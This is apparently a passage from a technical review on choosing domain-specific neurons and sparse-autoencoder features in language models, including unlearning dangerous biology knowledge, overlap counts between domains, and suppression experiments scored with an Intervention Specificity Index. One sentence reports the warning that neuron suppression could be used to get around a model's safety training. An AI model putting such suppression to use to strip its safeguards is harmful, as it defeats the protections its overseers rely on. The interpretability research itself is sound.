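A feature passes if its ratio is in, say, the top 5 per cent, which leaves roughly 800 features in an SAE with about 16,000. Muhamed and colleagues then rank these by forget score alone and keep the top few, such as 20, to leave out noisy features.

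In the six-neuron example, a gate that admits the three highest ratios keeps D, B and F. Ranking these by target score puts B first, D second and F last. The ratio is used only to select neurons that are specific enough, so a high ratio can't move a weak neuron to the top.

Muhamed and colleagues also give an argument for squaring the activations. Suppose that a feature shifts the model's output by an amount proportional to its activation $f_j$, and write $\mathbf{u}_j$ for the shift per unit of activation. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the output, the expected change in KL divergence from setting the feature to zero on a dataset $D$ is

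$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{u}_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[f_j^2\right].$$

If $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the same on both datasets, the first factor cancels in the ratio. The ratio then compares the actual damage to the forget set with that to the retain set, without anyone having to intervene on the model. The factor doesn't cancel in the second step, which compares different features, so a feature with a high forget score but a small $\mathbf{u}_j$ could rank above one that matters more. Real models are unlikely to respond to a feature the same way in every context, so the ratio is only an approximation.

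One experiment compares this selection with the fixed limit, using the same kind of intervention for both. The features that Muhamed and colleagues selected lowered accuracy on the dangerous biology questions by about 8 per cent more on average, and accuracy on unrelated questions was comparable. This favours the newer rule, but the two selections also differ in their gate and in whether they use squared activations or frequencies, so the gain may not come from the ratio.

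*CRISP* (2025) selects features by a difference and then by a ratio. It counts the tokens on which each feature is active in the target text and in the retain text, and takes the features with the largest difference between the two counts. It then drops any feature whose ratio of total activation on the target text to total activation on the retain text is too low. In the example, B, D and C have the three largest differences, and a minimum ratio of 2 would then remove C. Selecting by difference first keeps out rarely active features, which can't have a large difference in counts. The two texts need to be about the same length, because a longer target text would increase every feature's difference.

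Any rule based on activations can still fail when an intervention removes more than the activation. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a simple example. A feature represents a direction in the model's internal state and activates only when the state points along that direction, not against it. Suppose the state extends 1 unit along the direction on forget text and 2 units against it on retain text. The squared activations are 1 and 0, so the feature looks specific to the forget text. But if the researcher deletes the state's whole component along that direction, positive or negative, the squared size of the change is 1 on the forget text and 4 on the retain text.

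The paper finds the same mismatch in a real model. The selected features had a higher total squared activation on forget text at all three stages examined, but at two of them, removing the same directions could take more away from the retain text. Setting the feature's activation to zero would avoid this problem, because it is already zero on retain text. The RACE filter carries a similar risk even with ordinary suppression, because neurons with large negative contributions on the reference text can pass it.

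### Comparing many domains at once

The rules so far compare one target with one reference set. With several domains, a researcher can instead treat a neuron as shared when its activity is spread over many of them. Each domain then serves as a reference set for the others.

Chen and colleagues apply this to individual questions. For each question, they make a shortlist of neurons whose attribution (the estimated contribution to the correct answer) is above a threshold. They then multiply the attribution by a discount for neurons that appear on many shortlists:

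$$\text{score}(n) = \text{attribution}(n)\times\log\frac{Q}{q_n+1} ,$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions and $q_n$ is the number of shortlists that include neuron $n$. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to words that occur in many documents. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking, and the figures below use natural logarithms.

One of their datasets has 552 exam questions from six school subjects. A neuron on a single shortlist has its attribution multiplied by 5.6, and a neuron on half of them by about 0.7, so the widely shared neuron needs about eight times the attribution to get the same score. The neurons for option letters and common words still had enough attribution to stay high on the list, so Chen and colleagues added a second step, which deletes every neuron that appears on more than a set percentage of the shortlists.

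This discount is useful for finding neurons tied to one question, but not for finding neurons tied to a subject. A neuron that helps with all 100 maths questions and nothing else would be an ideal maths neuron. The formula multiplies its attribution by only 1.7, less than a third of the multiplier for a neuron on one shortlist, because other maths questions count as evidence of sharing just as geography questions do.

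Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, compare whole languages instead. Their method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), starts with the probability $p_k$ that a neuron's activation is above zero on text in language $k$, which they estimate from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. They divide these probabilities by their sum to get shares $p'_k$, and calculate the entropy

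$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k .$$

A neuron's entropy is zero when all its activity is in one language and highest when its activity is spread evenly across languages. Tang and colleagues keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. The next table shows the calculation for four imaginary neurons and three languages.

| Imaginary neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | Entropy |
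|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often active, mostly in French | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Rarely active, mostly in French | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.64 |
| Active in French and Spanish | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Active in every language | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The first two neurons have the same entropy, although one is active a hundred times as often as the other. To remove the rarely active one, Tang and colleagues require an activation probability above the 95th percentile of all such probabilities in at least one language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, this threshold is 0.515. The threshold also determines which language a neuron belongs to, since entropy doesn't indicate that. The third neuron passes for both French and Spanish, so LAPE can label a neuron language-specific even if two languages share it.

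The threshold would exclude the imaginary algebra neuron from the first section, which is active at one token in ten, even if that neuron were never active outside maths. Requiring frequent activity makes more sense for a language, which affects nearly every token, than for a skill that the model uses only occasionally. The threshold also doesn't exclude neurons that are often but weakly active, because LAPE counts an activation of 0.01 the same as an activation of 10. Tang and colleagues tried a version based on average activation values, but suppressing the neurons it selected interfered more with other languages.

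Later studies adjusted these cut-offs. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to newer models and 21 languages. They removed neurons that never exceed the 95th percentile, ranked the rest by entropy, and used the 95th percentile again to assign the remaining neurons to languages.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied the method to SAE features, which are active less often than neurons. A feature must be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the text examples in at least one language. It counts as specific to one language only if its activation probability in every other language is below half of its highest. This test rejects the table's French and Spanish neuron. But with the study's 15 languages, the test alone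 would accept a feature with a probability of 0.50 in one language and 0.24 in each of the other fourteen. That feature's entropy would be 2.68, close to the maximum of 2.71.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, use a simpler measure that keeps track of the domain. For each neuron $n$, they take the average absolute activation $M_{d,n}$ in each domain $d$ and calculate the domain's share of the total:

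$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}+\epsilon} .$$

With four domains, a neuron that is equally active in all of them has a share of 0.25 in each. Armstrong and colleagues call a neuron strongly selective if its highest share is above 0.60, which means it is more than one and a half times as active in that domain as in the other three combined.

They suppress the neurons with the highest shares for each domain, up to 2 per cent of all neurons in the model, rather than only those that pass this threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, this comes to about 5,000 neurons for each of English, code, Spanish and Chinese, or 20,000 in all. Only about 2,900 neurons pass the 0.60 threshold for any of the four, so most of the neurons they suppress are less selective than the threshold requires.

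Another rule is to exclude, before ranking, the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation over all domains, about 250 in this model. Suppressing these neurons harms every domain, so including them would make the damage from any selection look larger than it is. But a neuron can have a high average without being broadly active. A neuron with an activation of 400 on code and zero on three other domains has the same average as one with 100 on all four. This rule would exclude neuron G first, even though its share on the target is 0.92.

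With only two datasets, ranking by share gives the same order as ranking by ratio, so D comes first, then B, then F. F's share of 0.83 would pass the 0.60 threshold. Armstrong and colleagues set no minimum activity, and the small $\epsilon$ protects only against neurons whose total activity is about as small as $\epsilon$.

In a pilot experiment with full multiple-choice questions, the model's internal states at the last token grouped by the answer letter it was about to choose rather than by subject. Armstrong and colleagues removed the answer options from the input before measuring activity on exam subjects, whereas Chen and colleagues left them in and deleted the letter neurons afterwards. Removing the options seems safer when the task allows it, because a filter can only delete the format neurons it detects.

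### Exclusion, discounts and weak neurons

The rules differ in whether they exclude shared neurons or only rank them lower, and in how they handle neurons with little activity.

| Rule | What counts as shared | Treatment | Weak neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank filter | High rank on the reference set | Excludes | Rank low, but can enter if the exclusion list is long |
| Set difference | On both top lists | Excludes | Never selected |
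| Ratio | Low target score relative to reference score | Ranks lower | Can come first unless $\epsilon$ is large |
| Difference or penalty | High reference score relative to target score | Ranks lower | Rank below strong specific neurons |
| Fixed limit on retain text | Active on too many retain tokens | Excludes | Rarely active ones rank low, faint ones may not |
| Ratio gate, then target score | Ratio below a percentile | Excludes | Can pass the gate, but then rank low |
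| Frequency discount | On many questions' shortlists | Discounts, then excludes the most common | Fail the attribution threshold |
| Entropy with activity threshold | Activity spread over many languages | Excludes | Rarely active ones fail, faint ones may not |
| Domain share | Activity spread over domains, or very high average activity | Ranks lower, but excludes the most active 0.1% | Can come first |

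Selecting a shared neuron can damage unrelated tasks, while selecting a weak one mostly wastes a place in the selection. If 40 of 97 selected neurons in a layer are almost never active, the researcher is in effect suppressing only 57. This will probably cause little collateral damage but also little damage to the target, so the selection may look precise only because it has so little effect. Comparing two rules at the same budget can therefore be misleading. It would be fairer to increase each rule's budget until both do the same damage to the target, and then compare the damage elsewhere.

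Outright exclusion can fail in the opposite way, by discarding neurons that matter a lot to the target. *SIMU* (2025), a study of unlearning, compared acting only on neurons critical to the forget set alone with also acting on "dual neurons", which are critical to both the forget and retain sets. Including the dual neurons gave slightly better results, even on the retain set. The difference wasn't clearly significant, and the two sets contained very similar examples, which makes a clean separation unusually hard. When the target and reference are that similar, a discount or a ratio gate seems a better starting point than excluding every neuron they share.

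## Counting how many neurons different domains share

Reference-set filtering changes which neurons are selected only if some neurons rank near the top on both the target set and the reference set. Researchers can count these neurons without suppressing any, by scoring one model's neurons on several kinds of text and comparing the top-ranked neurons for each.

### Maths, code and Wikipedia articles

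Wang and colleagues used unfiltered RACE scores to count the neurons that different domains share. In each layer, they listed the top neurons for maths problems, Python tasks and Wikipedia articles. They divided the number of neurons on all three lists by the number on at least one, which extends Jaccard overlap to three sets, then averaged the result over layers.

| Neurons listed per layer | Attention overlap | MLP overlap | Ratio |
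|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 3.1 |
| Top 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 2.3 |
| Top 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 1.9 |

The attention lists have far more in common than the MLP lists, although the gap narrows as the lists get longer.

Wang and colleagues take 0.264 to mean that roughly 26 per cent of the selected attention neurons are common to all three domains. That is true of the three lists pooled together, but the common neurons make up a larger part of each single list. Suppose three lists of 100 neurons have 50 in common, and no other neuron is on more than one list. The pool then contains 200 neurons and the overlap is 0.25, although half of every list is common. In general, if the common neurons make up a fraction $f$ of each list, the three-way overlap $J$ satisfies

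$$\frac{f}{3-2f} \;\le\; J \;\le\; \frac{2f}{3-f}.$$

The lower limit applies when the lists share no other neurons, and the upper limit applies when every remaining neuron is on exactly two lists. An overlap of 0.264 therefore means that all three domains share 35 to 52 per cent of each attention list. For MLP neurons, an overlap of 0.085 means that they share 12 to 22 per cent of each list.

These percentages roughly indicate how much of a selection a filter would replace. If the reference budget and the selection budget are both 1 per cent, a filter for maths replaces every neuron that is also on the Wikipedia list. These are the common neurons plus any that maths and Wikipedia share but code does not. The filter would therefore replace at least about a third of an attention selection and an eighth of an MLP selection. The amount also varies between layers, since the standard deviation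 across layers is 0.099 for attention and 0.052 for MLP neurons.

### The overlap of random lists

Even random lists share a few neurons. If a layer has $N$ neurons and each list contains a random fraction $p$ of them, two lists share $p^2N$ neurons on average and together contain about $(2p-p^2)N$. The expected overlaps of two and three lists are then approximately

$$J_2 \approx \frac{p}{2-p}, \qquad J_3 \approx \frac{p^3}{1-(1-p)^3}.$$

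At 1 per cent, the overlap expected by chance is 0.005 for two lists and 0.00003 for three. The MLP overlap of 0.085 is about 2,500 times the chance level for three lists.

Ratios like this can be large even when the overlap is small, because the chance level is close to zero. With lists of 10 per cent, chance rises to 0.004 and the ratio falls to 37, even though the measured overlap is higher. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares sets of neurons that help detect text from different language models. The average overlap between two sets was 0.073, or about 24 times chance, but two sets of equal size with that overlap share only about 14 per cent of their members.

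Random lists are also a weak baseline. Some neurons have long output vectors or are active on nearly all text, so they can score high on any dataset. Overlap above chance shows only that the rankings aren't independent, and hardly anyone would expect them to be.

### A list doesn't fully reproduce itself

An overlap of 1 is an unrealistic upper limit, because scores depend on which examples the researcher used. RACE's top 1 per cent of MLP neurons for Python had an overlap of 0.58 with the full-data list when scored on ten tasks, and 0.82 when scored on 100. If two lists for the same domain overlap by 0.58, an overlap of 0.29 between two domains is half of what identical domains would produce.

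Longer lists are somewhat more stable. With ten tasks, the MLP overlap was 0.64 for the top 5 per cent and 0.67 for the top 10 per cent. Attention lists are more stable than MLP lists, with an overlap of 0.71 at ten tasks for all three list lengths.

Noise in the Python lists lowers their overlap with lists from other domains, but it is much too small to explain why attention lists overlap three times as much as MLP lists. With 300 tasks, the top-1-per-cent stability figures are 0.95 for attention neurons and 0.92 for MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues don't report the same check for the other two domains.

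A proper ceiling would compare two separate samples of the same domain, not a subset with the full set.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this ceiling and the overlap between domains. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the six models in the study, has 128 experts per layer with 768 neurons each, and its router picks eight experts per token.

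Zhou and colleagues score a neuron by the total size of its writes,

$$I_j = \lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t \left(p_t\,a_{j,t}\right)^2},$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ and $p_t$ is the weight that the router gives to its expert, or zero if the router doesn't choose that expert. Unlike RACE, this score doesn't depend on the direction of the write, so a neuron that opposes the rest of its module can still rank high.

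The texts cover chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code. The first four come as both multiple-choice questions and ordinary text generation, and code comes only as generation, which makes nine groups. Zhou and colleagues split each group's 128 documents into halves. Comparing the lists from the two halves of one group gives the ceiling, and comparing lists from different groups gives the cross-domain overlap.

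They measure overlap as the number of neurons two lists have in common divided by the length of one list, $O = |A\cap B|/k$. This gives higher figures than Jaccard overlap, which divides by the size of the union and equals $J = O/(2-O)$ for lists of equal length. The chance level of $O$ is the fraction of all neurons that each list contains.

The table gives the range across the six models. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows where the cross-domain overlap lies between chance (0) and the ceiling (1): $(O_{\text{cross}}-\text{chance})/(O_{\text{same}}-\text{chance})$.

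| Neurons listed (= chance) | Same domain | Different domains | Distance from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.79–68.07% | 8.47–12.64% | 15–19% |
| 3.125% | 54.38–72.84% | 11.28–19.61% | 16–24% |
| 6.25% | 57.77–74.33% | 15.23–23.68% | 17–26% |
| 12.5% | 62.79–76.42% | 22.47–30.88% | 19–29% |

At 1 per cent, the same-domain figures correspond to Jaccard overlaps of about 0.34 to 0.52, and the cross-domain figures to about 0.04 to 0.07. The highest of these, about 0.52, is well below the 0.82 that RACE reached with 100 nested tasks. The two studies use different scores and models, but the nested subsets probably explain part of the difference.

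Much of the same-domain overlap comes from the router. If both halves of the maths text go to the same experts, their lists will overlap even if the neurons within each expert are chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues calculated this overlap by keeping the number of listed neurons in each expert fixed and choosing them at random. For Qwen3, with 6.25 per cent of neurons listed, the expected overlap was 37.70 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for fully random lists. The measured overlap was 66.13 per cent, so the two lists also share more neurons within experts than chance would predict.

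To remove the effect of how many tokens each expert receives, they also divided the scores by the square root of that number. In Qwen3, same-domain overlap fell from 66.13 to 49.21 per cent and cross-domain overlap rose from 16.33 to 21.45 per cent, so the gap between the two shrank by almost half.

The count probably understates how much domains share in some of these models. It includes only neurons in experts that the router can choose, and leaves out any shared blocks that run on every token, where broadly active neurons seem especially likely to be. The study doesn't cover attention channels either, so it can't test RACE's finding that these channels overlap more.

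### Question format and common tokens

Changing the format of the text also changes the list. Averaged over all models and list lengths, overlap between the two halves of a group was 67.31 per cent for multiple-choice text and 60.93 per cent for generation. Overlap between the two formats of the same subject was only 35.08 per cent. This is still about twice the average between different groups, so subject and format both affect which neurons rank high. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of format, because the multiple-choice maths group also includes science questions.

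Format can also make unrelated subjects look alike. At 1 per cent, different subjects overlapped by 12.73 to 18.76 per cent when both were multiple choice, but only by 5.98 to 8.93 per cent when both were generation. Some of the difference may be due to code, which only the generation groups include, but it fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice tests bring up neurons for option letters.

Domains may also overlap because all texts share some words and punctuation. To test this, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the scores using only tokens that occur in every half of every group. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, but they made up 9 to 16 per cent of all positions. In OLMoE, one of the smaller models, cross-domain overlap at 6.25 per cent rose from 23.68 to 48.24 per cent, so common tokens account for part of what domains share.

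Yet same-domain overlap also rose, and the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap stayed at 74 to 91 per cent of its original size. The same token thus activates partly different neurons in a maths text and a medical text, presumably because the surrounding text differs. Ignoring a list of common words is therefore a poor substitute for using a reference set, because some domain-specific neurons are active on those words.

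### How the score affects the count

Some scores remove shared neurons before the lists are compared. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They gave each model pairs of inputs in which one differing detail changes the correct answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they then estimated how much the preference for the correct answer would change if that neuron took its activation from the other input.

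A neuron that is equally active on both inputs scores zero, so a neuron that only promotes commas should be excluded. The second input is much like a very closely matched reference set. With the top 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons, the average overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. The Jaccard overlap expected by chance at this list length is about 0.05 per cent. So tasks in different domains share some neurons even under a score that should remove the most generic ones.

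The 12.9 per cent comes from comparing different tasks, such as arithmetic and code, rather than two samples of one task, so it is not a ceiling in the sense used above. The pattern held in all six models, which have 24 to 123 billion parameters. In GPT-2, a much weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, the overlaps separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. A low overlap between two skills may therefore appear only in models that have those skills.

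The way neurons are scored can also make the lists nearly disjoint. Armstrong and colleagues, who rank neurons by each domain's share of their total activity, found Jaccard overlaps below 0.003 between the top 2 per cent for English, code, Spanish and Chinese. This is less than the 0.010 expected for two random lists of that length. The overlap is so low because each neuron's shares add up to 1. If English accounts for 80 per cent of a neuron's activity, code can account for at most 20 per cent, so the neuron is unlikely to rank near the top for both. The low overlap therefore doesn't mean that English and code use separate neurons.

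Overlap can also be desirable. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, posed the same sums to Llama-3 models as symbols, Python code and word problems. A neuron that ranks high in all three formats is a good candidate for an arithmetic neuron. A candidate for removal would instead rank high on maths, code and Wikipedia articles. Using the word problems as a reference set when studying symbolic sums would discard the neurons that do arithmetic in both.

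Naganna and colleagues found that overlap between the three formats peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell as the lists grew, although chance overlap rises with list length. They reasoned that overlap would have kept rising if the formats relied on a large pool of generic neurons. The peak suggests a small common core at the top of the lists, followed by neurons that matter more in one format than in the others. In RACE's count, MLP overlap between maths, code and Wikipedia articles rises from the top 1 per cent to the top 10 per cent, with no such peak in that range.

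### Selectivity in larger models

Larger models have more neurons to devote to separate domains, but Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that only a shrinking share of neurons separates domains more cleanly as models grow. They studied "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other, independently trained models. Two neurons in different models are counterparts if, on the same text, each is the neuron in its own model whose activations correlate most strongly with the other's. Being common to several models doesn't imply that a neuron is common to several domains.

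In language models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew approximately as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons as another therefore has about 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of the total is only 14 to 31 per cent as large.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of limited capacity. They assume that the $r$-th most important feature has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and that a network has a fixed budget per neuron for keeping features separate. The best use of that budget is to give the most important features fairly clean neurons of their own and leave the rest in superposition. The number of clean neurons then grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than $N$. In the model, features that already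 have their own neurons also become cleaner as the network grows.

To test this, they measured whether a neuron's output vector points towards a few particular tokens or weakly towards many. Rosetta neurons became more selective in larger models, while the remaining neurons stayed unselective. In the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same data, the text that activates Rosetta neurons most strongly also shifted towards code and maths, but the text that activates the other neurons did not.

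Two neurons that both activate on the target can differ greatly in how specific they are to it. Dravid and colleagues used single neurons to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages, and measured success by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A Rosetta neuron scored 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random sample, apparently because it responds to web programming in general. A ranking based only on JavaScript text could include both neurons.

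The study didn't compare the top neurons for different domains, so its results don't show whether they overlap less in larger models. Zhou and colleagues' figures show no obvious trend with model size. The two models with the fewest neurons per layer, OLMoE and Qwen1.5, have the highest and lowest cross-domain overlap, respectively, at the 1 per cent threshold. However, the six models also differ in architecture and training data.

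### Overlap and importance

An overlap count shows roughly how many neurons a filter has to handle and where they are. It doesn't show how much harm suppressing them causes, because it counts the neurons at ranks 1 and 97 equally. Wang and colleagues saw general collapse when they suppressed as few as ten unfiltered neurons per layer, yet the shortest lists in their overlap count are several times longer. A few shared neurons at the top of the ranking might cause most of the harm, in which case the overlap at 1 per cent would be a poor guide to how much a selection needs filtering.

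A count also can't show whether the target behaviour depends on the shared neurons. Naganna and colleagues say this about their own overlap figures, and then test the neurons by intervening on them. The imaginary comma neuron and quantity tracker from the first section would each add one to the overlap, but only the quantity tracker is necessary for maths.

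## Suppressing neurons with and without the filter

Researchers can measure the harm that shared neurons cause by suppressing a selection and testing the model. Wang and colleagues do this on Qwen3-4B for code and maths. They make each selection twice, once directly from the target ranking and once after filtering against WikiText-2. The comparison here covers MLP neurons because attention selections had much weaker domain-specific effects with the filter.

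Six benchmarks measure the effect of suppressing neurons. The code benchmarks are MBPP+, which was also used to score neurons, and HumanEval+, a separate set of 164 Python tasks. The maths benchmarks are MATH-500, which was also used to score neurons, and AMC, a set of 134 problems from American school competitions. The knowledge benchmarks are MMLU-Redux, with 5,700 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA, with 198 expert-level science questions. Whether the target is code or maths, the four benchmarks outside that subject measure collateral damage.

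### Accuracy after suppression

Without the filter, suppressing ten or more neurons per layer severely degraded the model's output overall, so Wang and colleagues report results for five neurons per layer. With the filter, they suppress the top 1 per cent, or about 97 per layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Code, unfiltered (5) | Code, filtered (97) | Maths, unfiltered (5) | Maths, filtered (97) |
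|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 82.28 | 74.34 | 3.17 | 79.89 | 70.20 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.54 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 85.98 | 67.49 |
| MATH-500 | 94.40 | 92.80 | 85.41 | 63.60 | 29.00 |
| AMC | 87.31 | 82.83 | 75.11 | 29.11 | 11.94 |
| MMLU-Redux | 81.37 | 81.79 | 82.35 | 80.14 | 77.79 |
| GPQA | 45.45 | 44.95 | 52.53 | 44.44 | 40.40 |

Suppressing the filtered code selection removes almost all of the model's ability to write working Python. The model still solves 85 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, which require long written solutions, so it can still write coherent text. Its general knowledge scores don't fall, and most of the unintended loss is in maths. The filtered maths selection is less precise. Suppressing it leaves some maths ability intact and lowers the scores on every other benchmark, including the two for general knowledge.

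Wang and colleagues warn that people could also use this kind of suppression to deliberately degrade a model's capabilities or get around its safety training.

Suppressing the code neurons chosen without the filter reduces HumanEval+ accuracy to zero but lowers MBPP+ accuracy by only 8 points, even though the neurons were chosen on MBPP+. This is strange, because a model that had lost its Python ability should fail both. Two simpler ways of scoring neurons show the same pattern. Suppressing the neurons with the highest average activation leaves HumanEval+ accuracy at 3.66 and MBPP+ accuracy at 81.75, and suppressing those with the highest plain average alignment leaves the two accuracies at 0.00 and 75.13.

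One possible explanation is that the suppressed neurons affect how the model formats its answers to HumanEval+ tasks, so that the test program can't run otherwise correct code. HumanEval+ asks the model to complete a function from its header and description, whereas MBPP+ describes the task in a sentence or two. The paper has no sample outputs for this selection, so we can't check this explanation. Wang and colleagues instead take the large drop on the separate benchmark as evidence that the scores identify code neurons in general.

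### Larger and smaller selections

For code, Wang and colleagues also vary the size of the filtered selection.

| Share suppressed | Neurons per layer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.54 | 82.28 |
| 0.10% | about 10 | 82.93 | 75.93 |
| 0.25% | about 24 | 75.61 | 64.29 |
| 0.50% | about 49 | 40.24 | 59.26 |
| 0.75% | about 73 | 23.17 | 33.86 |
| 1.00% | about 97 | 1.22 | 3.17 |

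Accuracy declines steadily, which suggests that the model's Python ability depends on many of these neurons. If it depended on only one or two neurons per layer, most of the drop would come as soon as the selection included them.

The row for ten neurons per layer is the closest the paper has to an equal-size comparison. Suppressing ten filtered neurons per layer barely affects HumanEval+ and lowers MBPP+ by 6 points. Suppressing ten unfiltered neurons per layer causes severe general degradation, although the paper gives no figures for this. The filter therefore seems to remove a small number of top-ranked neurons whose suppression is very harmful.

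Finding those neurons may not require a full reference set. Armstrong and colleagues exclude the most active 0.1 per cent of neurons before ranking, and connect them with earlier findings of "massive activations" and "super weights". These are a tiny number of extremely large activations, or single weights, that the whole model depends on. If such neurons cause the collapse in Qwen3-4B, a very short exclusion list might prevent it. Wang and colleagues don't test shorter lists, so their results don't show how much the rest of the list contributes.

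### The Intervention Specificity Index

Wang and colleagues summarise each intervention with the Intervention Specificity Index (ISI), which compares target damage with collateral damage. It starts from the relative drop in accuracy on each benchmark:

$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}\right).$$

They average the drops over the target benchmarks to get $\Delta_T$ and over the other benchmarks to get $\Delta_G$. The index is then

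$$\mathrm{ISI} = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\Delta_T}{\Delta_G + 0.01}\right),$$

where the logarithm is natural and the constant 0.01 prevents division by zero.

For the filtered code selection, the two target drops are $(82.28-3.17)/82.28 = 0.961$ on MBPP+ and $(83.54-1.22)/83.54 = 0.985$ on HumanEval+, so $\Delta_T = 0.973$. Among the other benchmarks, MATH-500 has a drop of 0.095 and AMC of 0.140. MMLU-Redux and GPQA both improved, so they count as zero. Their average is $\Delta_G = 0.059$, and

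$$\mathrm{ISI} = \log\frac{0.973}{0.059+0.01} \approx \log 14.2 \approx 2.65 .$$

The same calculation reproduces the published values for the other three selections.

| Selection | Target damage | Collateral damage | ISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, unfiltered (5 per layer) | 0.548 | 0.020 | 2.91 |
| Code, filtered (97 per layer) | 0.973 | 0.059 | 2.65 |
| Maths, unfiltered (5 per layer) | 0.496 | 0.017 | 2.93 |
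| Maths, filtered (97 per layer) | 0.778 | 0.124 | 1.76 |

By this measure, the filtered selections are less specific than the unfiltered ones. In code, target damage is 1.8 times as large with the filter, but collateral damage is 3 times as large. In maths, target damage is 1.6 times as large and collateral damage is 7.4 times as large.

The filtered selections are also 19 times larger, so this result doesn't show that the filter makes a selection less specific. Target damage can't exceed 1, so once the model fails nearly every Python task, suppressing more neurons can only add collateral damage. On MBPP+, five unfiltered neurons per layer do only slightly more damage than ten filtered ones, so comparing the collateral damage of these two selections would be fairer. But the paper reports only the two code benchmarks for the smaller filtered selections, so their collateral damage is unknown.

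The unfiltered code ISI also depends heavily on the strange HumanEval+ result. If we measure target damage on MBPP+ alone, the unfiltered ISI falls from 2.91 to 1.17 while the filtered one stays at 2.64, which would make the filtered selection far more specific. In maths, the unfiltered selection still has the higher ISI when we measure target damage on MATH-500 alone, at 2.51 compared with 1.65 for the filtered one.

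Small collateral drops change the index a lot because they are in its denominator. The unfiltered code selection lowers AMC by 4.48 points, or six of 134 problems. If the model had still solved those six, the ISI would have been 3.47 instead of 2.91. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered code selections is only 0.26, smaller than that 0.56 difference, so it means little.

A ratio also doesn't show the size of the effect. AttnLRP, one of the gradient-based scores in the comparison, has an ISI of 1.15 for code without the filter and 1.07 with it. Suppressing the unfiltered selection reduces the model's code accuracy by less than 5 per cent on average, while suppressing the filtered one reduces it by 98 per cent and also does a lot of damage elsewhere. The two damage figures are more informative than the index, and it would help to report them together.

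Another problem is that the index does not correct for guessing, which can score 25 per cent on GPQA because each question has four options. Suppressing the filtered maths selection lowers the GPQA score from 45.45 to 40.40. This is a drop of 11 per cent on the index, but the model has lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

### Perplexity on Wikipedia text

Perplexity gives a much more favourable picture of the filter. The table shows how much it rises after suppression on each kind of text.

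| Selection | Python tasks | Maths problems | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, unfiltered (5 per layer) | +263.82% | +170.24% | +740.63% |
| Code, filtered (97 per layer) | +77.31% | +23.98% | +2.76% |
| Maths, unfiltered (5 per layer) | +16.86% | +34.57% | +58.56% |
| Maths, filtered (97 per layer) | +25.41% | +129.04% | +2.60% |

If the intact model had a perplexity of 10 on Wikipedia articles, suppressing the unfiltered code selection would raise it to 84, while suppressing the filtered one would raise it only to 10.3. Filtering reduces the KL divergence on the same text from 2.45 to 0.02. Suppressing either unfiltered selection harms performance on Wikipedia text more than on its own target, as expected if the top of the ranking consists largely of general-purpose neurons. Suppressing the filtered selections harms performance on their own target most.

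Budget can't explain this difference, because the filtered selections are larger. But WikiText-2 is both the reference set and the test of collateral damage. The filter excludes the neurons that contribute most to the model's updates on Wikipedia articles, so it isn't surprising that suppressing the rest hardly affects its predictions there. Neurons just below the cutoff could still matter, so the result isn't guaranteed, but perplexity on text not used in the selection would be much stronger evidence. Replacing WikiText-2 with a sample of web text gave similar benchmark scores, but Wang and colleagues don't report perplexity on held-out text for either version.

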